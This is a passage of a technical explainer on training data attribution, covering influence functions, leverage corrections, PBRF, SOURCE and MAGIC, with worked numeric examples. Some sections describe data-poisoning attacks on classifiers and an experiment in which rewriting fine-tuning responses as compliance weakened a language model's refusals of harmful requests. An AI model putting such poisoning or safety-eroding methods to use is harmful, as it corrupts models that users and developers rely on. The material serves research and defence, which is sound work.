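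To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four data sets. Half of each set was benign, and the other half was extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or faulty arithmetic. They removed examples according to each ranking, retrained, and had a language model rate the results for "evil" from 0 to 100. Concept Influence did best on all four sets. On insecure code, the score was about 1 percent after training on everything and around 10 percent after training only on a subset that attribution had selected as most influential. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data, whose subject has little to do with the trait. For sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user, projection difference did best on two of the sets.

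Another experiment used OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations with a small share of toxic material. The base model had an "evil" score of about 0.5 and scored 38 on a test of conversational ability. Training on all the data raised these scores to about 2.3 and 67. The vector filter gave the best result of any method. When trained on only the 5 percent of examples that this filter ranked safest, the model scored 67 on ability and 0.8 on "evil". The differences in "evil" are small on a scale of 100, but they show that a score with almost no counterfactual content can be a good filter, so its success as a filter is poor evidence that it measures influence.

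The approach also depends on the direction $\mathbf v$, and will miss the data responsible if a model can produce hostile text without activating it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, applied a related method to the preference training of OLMo 2, an open language model. They compared the activation differences of test prompts with those of *preference pairs*, in which training favors one response over another, and ranked the pairs by the angle between the two. By clustering the scores, they found a harmful behavior they had not specified in advance: distracting material in a prompt led the model to comply with the prompt. An angle between activations does not establish a cause, so they retrained the model on modified data to check the attribution.

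## What is changed: removing, reweighting or rewriting an example

An influence function describes the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, but people who use one usually want to know what would happen if they removed or corrected the example. For simple models, we can calculate all these effects exactly and see when one approximates another.

### Deriving the influence function

Suppose that training minimizes the average loss over $n$ examples,

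$$R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i;\theta),$$

and that $R$ is smooth and *strongly convex*, which means that it curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount. It then has a single lowest point, $\hat\theta$. If we give example $z_k$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the lowest point moves to

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\,\big[R(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z_k;\theta)\big].$$

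The gradient of this new objective is zero at its own lowest point, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla R(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

This equation defines $\theta(\epsilon)$ implicitly. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

$$\big[\nabla^2R(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla^2\ell(z_k;\theta(\epsilon))\big]\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

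At $\epsilon=0$ only the Hessian $H=\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$ remains in the brackets. Strong convexity guarantees that $H$ has an inverse, so

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_k;\hat\theta).$$

The negative gradient is the direction in which the example pulls the parameters. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ makes the movement larger in directions where the average loss is flat and smaller where it is steeply curved. The chain rule then converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the behavior measure:

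$$\frac{dB}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla B(q;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\hat\theta).$$

Under this sign convention, a positive influence means extra weight on the example raises the behavior measure. To estimate the effect of removal, we multiply the influence by $-1/n$, as before.

The derivation needs a meaningful second derivative, which some convex losses don't have. Koh and Liang trained a linear classifier with the hinge loss, which consists of two straight pieces joined at a corner. The formula considerably overestimated the effects of removal because the second derivative doesn't reflect how close an example lies to the corner. When they rounded off the corner slightly for the influence calculation, without retraining the classifier, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.95. The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point,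 which isn't true of neural networks.

### From a small weight change to removal

For the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12, the Hessian of the average squared loss is 2, and the gradient for the 12 is $2(6-12)=-12$. The derivative is therefore $-\tfrac12(-12)=6$, the rate behind the earlier estimate for removing the 12. In this case we can also write down the whole path, because $\theta(\epsilon)$ is a weighted mean:

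$$\theta(\epsilon)=\frac{6+12\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}=6+\frac{6\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}.$$

Its slope is $6/(1+\epsilon)^2$, which equals 6 at the start and about 10.7 when the weight on the 12 reaches zero. The influence function uses the initial slope for the entire distance. Li and colleagues express the effect of any gradual intervention as an integral of the slope along such a path. Here, the integral from 0 to −1/4 gives the exact change of −2.

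| Change to the 12 | Exact change in the mean | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Raise its weight by 1 percent | +0.015 | +0.015 |
| Count it twice | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| Remove it | −2 | −1.5 |

The influence function, a linear estimate, understates the effect of removing an example and overstates the effect of duplicating it. Doubling the example's weight and reversing the sign of the result therefore understates the effect of removal even more.

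### Leverage and exact removal in linear regression

The exact effect of removing the 12 is 4/3 of the estimate. Linear regression has a general formula for this ratio. Let the model predict $x^\top\theta$ for an input $x$, and let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs. The *residual* $e_k=y_k-x_k^\top\hat\theta$ is the gap between an example's target and the model's prediction, and its *leverage* is

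$$h_k=x_k^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_k.$$

If we raise the target $y_k$ by 1 and refit the model, the prediction at $x_k$ rises by $h_k$, the example's leverage. For example, the mean of four numbers rises by 1/4 when one of them rises by 1, so each number has a leverage of 1/4.

Removing example $k$ changes the matrix $X^\top X$ to $X^\top X-x_kx_k^\top$. Because the squared loss is exactly quadratic, a single *Newton step*, which jumps to the lowest point of the parabola with the current slope and curvature, reaches the new solution:

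$$\hat\theta_{-k}-\hat\theta=-(X^\top X-x_kx_k^\top)^{-1}x_k\,e_k=-\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_k\,e_k}{1-h_k}.$$

The second equality uses a standard identity for inverting a matrix after a change of this kind. The influence function gives the same expression without the denominator, so the exact effect is $1/(1-h_k)$ times the influence-function estimate, or 4/3 times when $h_k=1/4$.

The influence function underestimates the effect of removing an example because it removes the example's gradient but keeps its contribution to the curvature, which limits how far the parameters move. This contribution is negligible for most examples, but an example with high leverage may supply nearly all the curvature in some direction.

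The error can change a ranking. A regression through the origin with inputs 1, 1, 1 and 3 and targets 1, 5, 6 and 16 has a fitted slope of 5.

| Example (input, target) | Leverage | Estimated change in slope | Exact change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/12 | +0.33 | +0.36 |
| (1, 5) | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 6) | 1/12 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| (3, 16) | 3/4 | −0.25 | −1 |

The estimate ranks the first example highest, although removing the last one changes the slope almost three times as much as removing the first. The last example has a residual of only 1, partly because including it in the fit moved the line closer to it.

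The leverages in a linear regression add up to the number of parameters if the data determine all of them. With 1,000 examples and 10 parameters, the average leverage is 0.01 and the influence function is typically off by about 1 percent. With 500 parameters, the average is 0.5 and the exact effect is about twice the estimate. Koh and Liang's comparison on handwritten digits used a classifier with 7,840 parameters trained on 55,000 examples, with a penalty on large parameters that reduces leverage further. We should therefore expect roughly the close match they found between prediction and retraining.

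Even in a large data set, a few examples can have high leverage because they share a rare feature. If only $m$ examples have a feature with its own parameter, each has a leverage of at least $1/m$. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict hospital readmission for 20,000 diabetic patients and left only four young children in the data, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four children in the training set were estimated to be 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. In a linear regression, each child would have a leverage of at least 1/4, so even these large influence estimates would be too low.

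### Rescaled influence functions

For models other than linear regression, a Newton step is no longer exact, but it still accounts for the curvature that disappears with the example. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose using the Newton step for each example in place of the ordinary influence. In logistic regression this only requires dividing the ordinary estimate by $1-h_k$, with

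$$h_k=\hat y_k(1-\hat y_k)\,x_k^\top H^{-1}x_k,$$

where $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability and $H$ is now the Hessian of the summed loss. The factor $\hat y_k(1-\hat y_k)$ is largest at 0.5, so an example that the model classifies with confidence has little leverage even if its input is unusual. The correction needs no additional matrix inversion, and Rubinstein and Hopkins found the extra running time negligible. They define influence as the effect of lowering an example's weight, so their signs are the opposite of those above.

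Rubinstein and Hopkins, who presented the method at NeurIPS, tested it on five two-class problems involving images, emails and sounds. For each problem, they computed fixed features with an existing method and trained a logistic regression on them. The number of features ranged from about a fifth of the number of examples to slightly more than that number. They removed 0.1 to 5 percent of the training set, chosen in several ways, and refitted the model each time. The rescaled estimates, summed over the removed examples, were close to the actual changes in nearly every case, while the ordinary estimates were usually too small. The exceptions included the sound data, where the rescaled estimates were also imperfect. They reported the results as plots rather than error figures, so we can't give the average improvement as a number.

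If every example had the same leverage, rescaling would multiply all the scores by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that this is why influence functions often rank removals correctly while underestimating the size of their effects. On photographs of cats and dogs, however, the ranking was also wrong. The degree of underestimation depended on how the removed examples were chosen, so a set with a larger predicted effect could have a smaller actual one.

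The correction matters less when data are plentiful. On film reviews with 512 features, the two estimates were similar with the full 40,000 training examples and diverged as the training set shrank. A strong penalty on large parameters also made the estimates more similar, because removing an example doesn't change the penalty's curvature.

Testing single examples isolates the effect of leverage. Rubinstein and Hopkins took an image from the test set of a truck-and-automobile classifier, gave it the wrong label and added it to the training data. They estimated how removing it would change the model's score for that same image. The ordinary influence function tended to underestimate this change, and the rescaled version was much closer. A defender who uses influence to search for poisoned examples might therefore miss one that strongly affects its target. Rubinstein and Hopkins acknowledge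 that the rescaled score isn't a secure defense either, and they tested it only on logistic regression.

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, a second paper by Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), proves how the errors grow for logistic regression with random Gaussian inputs. It assumes that the number of training examples $n$ is much larger than the square of the number of parameters $d$. When one random example is removed, the average error in the parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, is of order $d/n^2$ for the Newton step and $d^{3/2}/n^2$ for the influence function. Since removing the example moves the parameters by roughly $\sqrt d/n$, the influence function's relative error is about $d/n$, which is also the average leverage in a linear regression.

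### What "removal" leaves open

The formulas above compare two fully trained models. When training stops before it reaches a lowest point, we also have to decide what happens to the steps in which the removed example would have taken part. Imagine a model that starts at 0, goes through the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12 twice, and moves halfway toward each number as it comes. It ends at about 8.63, and "removing the 12" could mean any of the following:

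| Change | Effect on the final value |
|---|---|
| Skip the 12 in the first pass only | −0.24 |
| Skip it in the second pass only | −3.37 |
| Skip it in both passes | −3.85 |
| Skip it in both and keep going through 2, 4, 6 until eight steps are complete | −4.94 |
| Put an 8 in its place in both passes | −2.13 |

Skipping the 12 in the first pass hardly matters because the second pass overwrites most of its effect. The number of training steps, however, changes the result here by more than one unit. Replacement, by contrast, keeps both the number of examples and the number of steps the same. It suits questions such as what would have happened if a publisher's article had been unavailable and the developer had used another one.

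The same ambiguity occurs with language models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 64,000 examples in a single pass, with 128 per step, and tested deleting 1,600 of them. They describe deletion both as giving the examples zero weight and as taking them out of the data. With zero weight, training still has 500 steps, and about three examples per step, on average, contribute nothing. Taking the examples out shortens training to about 488 steps and moves most of the remaining examples into different batches. Luo and colleagues fixed the order of the data so that reshuffling wouldn't affect the comparison, but a fixed order doesn't prevent this shift.

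A penalty on large parameters raises a similar problem even at the lowest point. If the objective is the average loss plus a fixed penalty, we can remove an example in two ways. Setting its weight to zero lowers the total weight of the data relative to the penalty, while taking a new average over the remaining $n-1$ examples restores the balance. To first order, the effects computed in these two ways differ by the same amount for every example, so the ranking of examples stays the same. But that amount is of order $1/n$, as is the effect of a single example, so it can reverse the sign of small effects. Koh and Liang avoid the problem by including a share of the penalty in each example's loss.

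### Changing an example's content

We can apply the same derivation when an example stays in the data but its content changes. Koh and Liang move weight gradually from the old version $z_k$ to a new version $z_k'$, which is possible even if nothing lies between the two, as with the labels "spam" and "not spam". Moving the full weight of $1/n$ gives the estimate

$$\hat\theta'-\hat\theta\approx-\frac1n H^{-1}\big[\nabla\ell(z_k';\hat\theta)-\nabla\ell(z_k;\hat\theta)\big].$$

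(At least one version of their paper has the opposite sign here, but the sign above is correct because the new example gains weight.) Replacing the 12 with an 8 gives an estimated change of −1, which is also the exact change. They match because the curvature in linear regression depends only on the inputs, so changing a target doesn't affect it, and the estimate is exact at any leverage.

In any linear regression, the influence-function estimate for removing an example equals the exact effect of changing its target to the model's current prediction. Suppose we replace the 12 with 6, the value the model already predicts, instead of with 8. The mean falls to 4.5, and this change of exactly −1.5 matches the influence-function estimate for removing the 12, which is inaccurate for removal itself. The two match because the relabeled example has zero gradient at the current parameters but still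 contributes its curvature to the loss.

Removal scores can also guide relabeling. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a tenth of the emails in a set of 4,147, then ranked all the emails by the estimated effect of removing each one on its own loss. By checking emails in this order and correcting the wrong labels, they repaired the data with fewer checks than when they started with the highest-loss emails. To first order, correcting a label here is similar to removing the email, because an email with a corrected label usually agrees with the model's prediction and therefore has a small gradient.

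Deliberate changes to the input can have much larger effects. In another of Koh and Liang's experiments, a classifier for dogs and fish had 1,800 training images and correctly identified 591 of 600 test images. For each of those 591, they used influence functions to alter one training image in a way invisible to the eye, then retrained the top layer of the network. This made the model misclassify 57 percent of the 591 images. Altering two training images per test image raised the share to 77 percent, and altering ten caused errors on all but one. Editing an example lets us choose a new direction for its influence on the model, while reducing its weight can only weaken the influence it already has.

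### Rewriting a language model's training responses

Luo and colleagues compared changing the weights of training examples with rewriting them, in four open language models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied *abstention*, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer or rests on a false assumption. They measured it by the average log-probability of short abstaining answers to 300 questions. They used influence functions to rank the 64,000 fine-tuning examples and selected the top and bottom 1,600 (2.5 percent each). The top examples, which they call "helpful", should encourage abstention, and the bottom ones, which they call "harmful", should discourage it.

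The researchers then deleted each selected set, doubled its weight, or kept the instructions and replaced the responses. The new responses were either stock abstentions or stock statements of compliance, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." They retrained from the same base model every time and applied the same interventions to random examples. Deletion and double weight gave no reliable advantage over random selection and sometimes moved the behavior the wrong way. Other weights and other numbers of examples didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the selected responses as abstentions raised *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, in every model:

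| Model | Unmodified | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting them as statements of compliance lowered recall. When recall increased, the models also declined more questions that they should have answered. In Qwen3.5-2B, rewriting the "harmful" examples reduced the share of abstentions that were correct from 74.6 to 63.8 percent, while overall accuracy stayed close to 69 percent. The models abstained more often, but there is little sign that they got better at distinguishing the questions they should decline from those they should answer.

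Influence-based selection had a less consistent advantage in a second test, which measured how well OLMo2-7B refused harmful requests. On HarmBench, a collection of such requests, rewriting random responses as compliance lowered the safety score from 0.841 to 0.631, and rewriting the "helpful" ones lowered it to 0.416. On harmful requests from WildJailbreak, another collection, rewriting the random set lowered the score almost as much as rewriting the "helpful" set, and more than rewriting the "harmful" set.

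Luo and colleagues present these results as evidence that influential examples can affect a model in ways that reweighting fails to reveal. They also state that rewriting does not test the influence function's prediction, since the new response has a different gradient. The prediction concerned the effect of giving the original responses more or less weight, and the experiments that tested it most directly gave it little support. The success of rewriting is not evidence for that prediction, but it shows that the scores can be useful for finding instructions whose responses are worth changing.

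A decomposition by Li and colleagues suggests why the scores might work for this purpose. They write a first-order influence score as

$$-\,s_B(q)^\top K(q,x_k)\,s_\ell(z_k),$$

where $s_B$ is the rate at which the behavior measure changes with the model's outputs on the query, $s_\ell$ is the corresponding rate for the training loss, and $K$ describes how strongly training on the input $x_k$ affects outputs on the query. A very large or very small score often means that $K$ is large. Rewriting the response changes $s_\ell$ but may leave much of this connection in place. The sign of the original score would then matter little, which fits the finding that both ends of the ranking were good places to intervene. On OLMo2-1B, ranking by the size of the score regardless of its sign also worked well, and both versions did better than TRAK, plain gradient similarity and several other ways of selecting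 examples. In a language model the separation is only approximate, because the input for each token includes the earlier tokens of the response.

The failure of reweighting is harder to explain. The influence scores were approximations, the models had seen the data only once, and the log-probability of a stock abstention may not track whether a judge counts a real response as abstaining. The models may also have learned the same behavior from other examples, so removing 1,600 made little difference. Deletion at this scale can work. In Dai and colleagues' grammar experiments, removing the most influential 2.5 percent of sentences reduced accuracy much more than removing random ones did, but those models were far smaller, and the researchers trained them from scratch on the data in question.

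Luo and colleagues also used the model trained on the original data to calculate influence scores for the new abstaining responses. The scores rose for both selected groups, and they rose most for the "harmful" examples, which had discouraged abstention and now encouraged it. Rewriting those examples also produced the largest final increase in recall in three of the four models. The replacement formula uses the difference between the old and new scores, so this comparison, unlike the original ranking, concerns the rewriting that the researchers did.

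## Which training run is imagined: starting afresh or continuing from the trained model

Retraining without an example can start from the initial parameters or from the finished model's parameters. The two runs can end at different parameters even if both fit the remaining data perfectly. This can happen in a linear model with two parameters, which predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ for an input $(x_1,x_2)$. Suppose one training example has input (1, 0) and target 1, and the other has input (1, 1) and target 3. With squared loss, gradient descent fits both exactly, at the parameters (1, 2).

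If we remove the second example, every model with $\theta_1=1$ fits the first equally well, whatever the value of $\theta_2$. Retraining from (0, 0) ends at (1, 0), because the remaining example has a second input of 0 and its gradient never changes $\theta_2$. Continuing from the trained model changes nothing, because the loss on the remaining example is already zero. The original model predicts 2 for the query (0, 1), so removing the second example changes the prediction by −2 if we retrain from zero and by 0 if we continue.

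The influence function also gives 0, because the model fits the second example exactly, which makes that example's gradient zero. Both examples have a leverage of 1, so the leverage correction doesn't help: dividing by $1-h_k$ gives zero over zero.

When a neural network has more parameters than training examples, many settings of the parameters reach the same training loss, and the starting point helps determine which one training finds. Researchers call retraining from the initial parameters *cold-start* retraining and continuing from the trained ones *warm-start* retraining. Koh and Liang used a warm start when they checked their estimates on a small network.

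### Five steps from retraining to an influence estimate

By 2022, several studies had found that influence functions poorly predict the effect of retraining a neural network, and one had called them "fragile". In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause. They began with cold-start retraining and changed one element at a time until they reached the number that an influence function gives in practice.

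The first change is from a cold start to a warm start. Bae and colleagues call the resulting difference the *warm-start gap*, and this gap accounts for the whole discrepancy in the two-parameter model. For quadratic losses in general, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest its starting point, so different starting points usually lead to different solutions.

The second is the *proximity gap*. The Hessian of a neural network often has no inverse, so implementations add a small number $\lambda$, the *damping*, to the curvature in every direction. Damping has the same effect as adding a penalty for moving the parameters away from their trained values, and it resembles stopping the continued training after a limited number of steps.

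The *non-convergence gap* arises because engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. If we remove an example from the training data and continue training such a model, much of the change in the model comes from the extra training and would have happened without the removal. To exclude this change, Bae and colleagues replace the training loss with one that the current parameters already minimize.

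The last two steps are approximations. *Linearization error* comes from using a slope to estimate the effect of removing data completely, as the influence function does. *Solver error* comes from using iterative methods to approximate the inverse Hessian. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) aims to improve this step. Bae and colleagues call only these two steps "errors" and call the first three "gaps", because the first three separate different questions about the model.

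We can illustrate the sequence with the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12. Suppose training stopped early, at 3 instead of at their mean, 6, and the damping is 1.

| Way of removing the 12 | Change from 3 |
|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch to the lowest loss | +1 |
| Continue from 3 to the lowest loss | +1 |
| Add the penalty for moving | +0.6 |
| Replace the loss so that 3 is already optimal | −1.8 |
| Use the slope instead of the full removal | −1.5 |

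The warm-start gap is zero because this loss has a single lowest point, and the solver error is zero because the division is exact. The sign changes at the non-convergence step. Retraining raises the parameter from 3 to 4 because the original model was undertrained, but removing the 12 by itself lowers the parameter because the 12 pulls it upward.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The first three steps together define a new target for influence functions, which Bae and colleagues call the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped. The PBRF for removing example $z_k$ is the solution of

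$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\frac1n\,\ell(z_k;\theta)+\frac\lambda2\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 .$$

The first term holds the model's outputs on the training data near their present values. Write $y_i$ for the new output on example $i$ and $y_i^s$ for the old one. The *Bregman divergence* $D_i$ is the part of the change in loss that a straight line through the old output misses:

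$$D_i=\ell_i(y_i)-\ell_i(y_i^s)-\nabla\ell_i(y_i^s)^\top(y_i-y_i^s).$$

For squared loss, the first term of the PBRF is the squared distance between the new and old predictions. For cross-entropy, minimizing this term amounts to training on the trained model's predicted probabilities instead of the original labels. The second term decreases as the loss on the removed example increases, and the third penalizes changes to the parameters.

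The removed example appears in both of the first two terms. If we combine its two contributions, its loss cancels and only a linear term remains:

$$D_k-\ell_k(y_k)=-\nabla\ell_k(y_k^s)^\top y_k+\text{constant}.$$

The PBRF therefore gives the model's output on $z_k$ a constant push in the direction that raises the loss on $z_k$, while penalizing any change in the model's outputs on the other $n-1$ examples. The size of the push depends on how badly the model fits $z_k$ now. In the two-parameter model the fit is perfect, so there is no push and the PBRF stays at (1, 2).

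### How closely influence estimates match each target

Bae and colleagues compared the targets by deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time, from the training data of each of several networks. The cold-start runs began from the same initial parameters as the original model. The warm-start and PBRF runs began from the trained parameters and lasted half as many *epochs*, or passes through the data. The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and actual changes in test loss for networks trained on handwritten digits. The Pearson rows measure linear agreement, and the Spearman rows compare only rankings.

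| Target and correlation | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, Pearson | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Cold start, Spearman | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Warm start, Pearson | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Warm start, Spearman | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.51 | 0.09 |
| PBRF, Pearson | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
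| PBRF, Spearman | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The multilayer perceptron, a plain network of fully connected layers, has a correlation of −0.55 but a rank correlation of 0.01. This suggests that a few extreme examples produced the negative value and the two sets of numbers were otherwise unrelated, rather than that the influence function had the effects backwards. With 20 points, chance alone gives a correlation above 0.44 or below −0.44 about one time in 20, so most of the cold-start and warm-start figures are compatible with no relationship. The PBRF figures are too high to be explained by chance, although the rankings for three of the five networks agree only moderately.

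Bae and colleagues also measured each of the five terms by how far it moved the models' outputs on the training data. In logistic regression, all five were small. In the neural networks, which included image classifiers, an autoencoder and a small language model, the three gaps were larger than the two errors. The non-convergence gap was the largest for the language model, which they trained for only ten epochs because it began to overfit.

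More damping makes the linear system easier to solve and keeps the parameters where the linear approximation is accurate, but it widens the proximity gap. A stronger penalty on large parameters reduced the overall discrepancy, because it makes the loss more like one with a single minimum. Removing more examples sharply increased the linearization error and widened the warm-start gap.

### Whether the local question is the right one

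Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are "giving accurate answers to a different question than is normally assumed", rather than being inherently fragile. The decomposition supports this diagnosis. Developers of these methods can also test a faster solver against the PBRF without differences between training runs obscuring the result. For a model whose training stopped early, the PBRF may be preferable to continued training, which mixes the effect of the example with the effect of training for longer.

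But most people who compute influence scores want to know what would have happened without the example, and the correlations in the table suggest that they would not learn this from the scores. Bae and colleagues built the PBRF by including in it each way the influence function departs from retraining, so the high correlation with the PBRF shows only that the remaining approximations are good. It doesn't show that the PBRF is a useful target, and nobody trains a model on its objective for its own sake.

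Everything the two-parameter model learned about $\theta_2$ came from the second example, yet that example's PBRF effect is zero. Likewise, if a language model has memorized a passage so well that its loss on it is nearly zero, the passage has almost no gradient at the final parameters and will get a low score, even if it is the only source of the memorized fact. PBRF scores are therefore poor evidence about where a model learned something. They are better suited to finding examples that the finished model fits badly, such as those with wrong labels, and Bae and colleagues report that the PBRF does find mislabeled examples.

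This limit also applies to the best-known use of influence functions on large language models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters, using the EK-FAC approximation, which handles each layer separately and factors its curvature into smaller matrices. The resulting scores estimate how a finished model would respond locally to a change in a passage's weight. They don't show whether a new pretraining run without the passage would behave the same way, and testing that at this scale would require pretraining the model again for each passage.

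### When only the final model is available

The developer of an open-weight model may not have released the training code or any intermediate checkpoints. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish this case from two others, in which the person doing the attribution can rerun the training algorithm or at least has saved checkpoints. With only the final model and the training data, they argue, we can't return to the original training run to find out what an example contributed. We can still measure the model's *sensitivity* to the example by training the model further with and without that example.

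They object that the PBRF uses an unusual objective "tailored specifically to be closer to influence functions", and propose ordinary further training as the standard. Starting from the final parameters, they train one copy on the full data and another on the data without example $k$. The score is the difference in the behavior measure between the two copies, averaged over random orders of the data:

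$$a_k=\mathbb E_\xi\big[B(q;\theta_{-k}(\xi))-B(q;\theta_{\mathrm{full}}(\xi))\big].$$

The subtraction removes the effect of training for longer. For the mean model that stopped at 3, further training ends at 4 without the 12 and at 6 with it, so the score is −2. This matches the leave-one-out effect between fully trained models. In the two-parameter model, further training changes neither copy, so the score is 0. Further training corrects for an unfinished model, but it can't recover effects that depended on the original starting point.

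In practice, the subtraction sometimes left a bias that varied from epoch to epoch. Wei and colleagues therefore subtracted the average result over all the leave-one-out runs. The resulting scores average to zero over the examples tested, so they measure the effect of removing each example relative to the others, not its absolute effect.

The team used these scores to test eight gradient-based methods on four tabular datasets, one image dataset and one dataset of film-review sentences. They left out 50 or 100 training examples one at a time and repeated each run with 100 random orders. Gradient similarity matched the scores well after a little further training, but less well as training went on. The match for influence functions declined less over longer runs, but was never as close as gradient similarity's best. All the methods did much worse on the images and sentences than on the tabular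 data.

Averaging over more random orders improved the match, and 10 to 20 orders gave most of the benefit. The amount of further training is still an arbitrary choice, and Wei and colleagues leave open which amount is right. Ten further steps and ten further epochs define different sensitivities, and a different method approximates each one best.

### Following an example through training

Someone who has the training records can return to the beginning. *Unrolled differentiation* treats the whole training run as one long formula and asks how its final output responds to an example's weight. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change as the weight of example $z_k$ increases. For gradient descent with learning rate $\eta_t$ and $b$ examples per batch,

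$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\delta_t\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss and $\delta_t$ counts how often the example appears in the batch. The second term adds a new push whenever the model trains on the example. The first carries earlier pushes forward and shrinks them in directions where the loss curves upward.

Both parts appear in the model from the previous section, which goes twice through 2, 4, 6 and 12, moving halfway toward each number. The 12 pushes the parameter up by 3.88 in the first pass and by 3.37 in the second. The four later steps each halve the first push, reducing it to 0.24, so the estimated effect of skipping the 12 in both passes is −3.61. The actual effect is −3.85. The estimate falls short because skipping the second 12 also skips one of the halvings of the first push. An influence function can't distinguish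 the two passes because it uses only the final parameters.

Exact unrolling was long impractical because it requires every intermediate set of parameters. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that no one had applied it to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments, treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one, and assumes that random variations at different steps are independent. They tested it on models with up to 120 million parameters, using six checkpoints per run.

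Within a segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, SOURCE replaces the inverse curvature $1/\sigma$ of an influence function with

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the curvature in a given direction. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the multipliers are:

| Curvature | Influence function | SOURCE | Influence function with damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
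| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |

The undamped influence function is right in steep directions, where training has time to settle. In flat directions, it predicts a large parameter change that the optimizer didn't have time to make. Damping of $1/(\eta K)$, which is 0.1 here, approximates the effect of limited training time fairly well. Bae and colleagues can therefore present ordinary damped influence functions as roughly the one-segment case of SOURCE. On this view, damping is part of the imagined training run as well as a numerical aid.

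Using several segments makes it possible to account for training in stages. If a developer pretrains a model on one data set and fine-tunes it on another, fine-tuning multiplies the effect of a pretraining example by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. With the same numbers, fine-tuning erases almost all of the effect where the curvature $\sigma$ is 1 and preserves about 90 percent of it where $\sigma$ is 0.01. An influence function computed on the combined data instead assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both stages.

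SOURCE estimates an average over random data orders, starting from one fixed initialization. Its scores predicted the results of retraining without groups of examples better than earlier methods did, especially for models that had not converged or had trained in stages. It takes about as much computation as one influence calculation per checkpoint.

### One model with all randomness fixed

An average over possible runs may not describe a particular deployed model. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) split the error of any prediction into two parts. The first is the difference between the prediction and the average outcome of retraining, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variation between runs on the same data, which no method can predict from the data alone. They eliminate this variation by fixing the initialization, the data order and every other random choice, and then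 ask how this model would have turned out with zero weight on some examples.

MAGIC computes the derivative by working backward through the training run. At each step it restores the state, records how the weight of each example in that batch affected the final measure, and passes the sensitivity back to the previous step. It stores only a few states and recomputes the rest, so its memory use grows only as $\log T$ for $T$ training steps.

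Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's predictions by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same random choices. When they removed 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 images used to train a ResNet-9, the predictions had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. Accuracy declined as they removed more of the data, up to 20 percent, where a straight-line estimate is less reliable.

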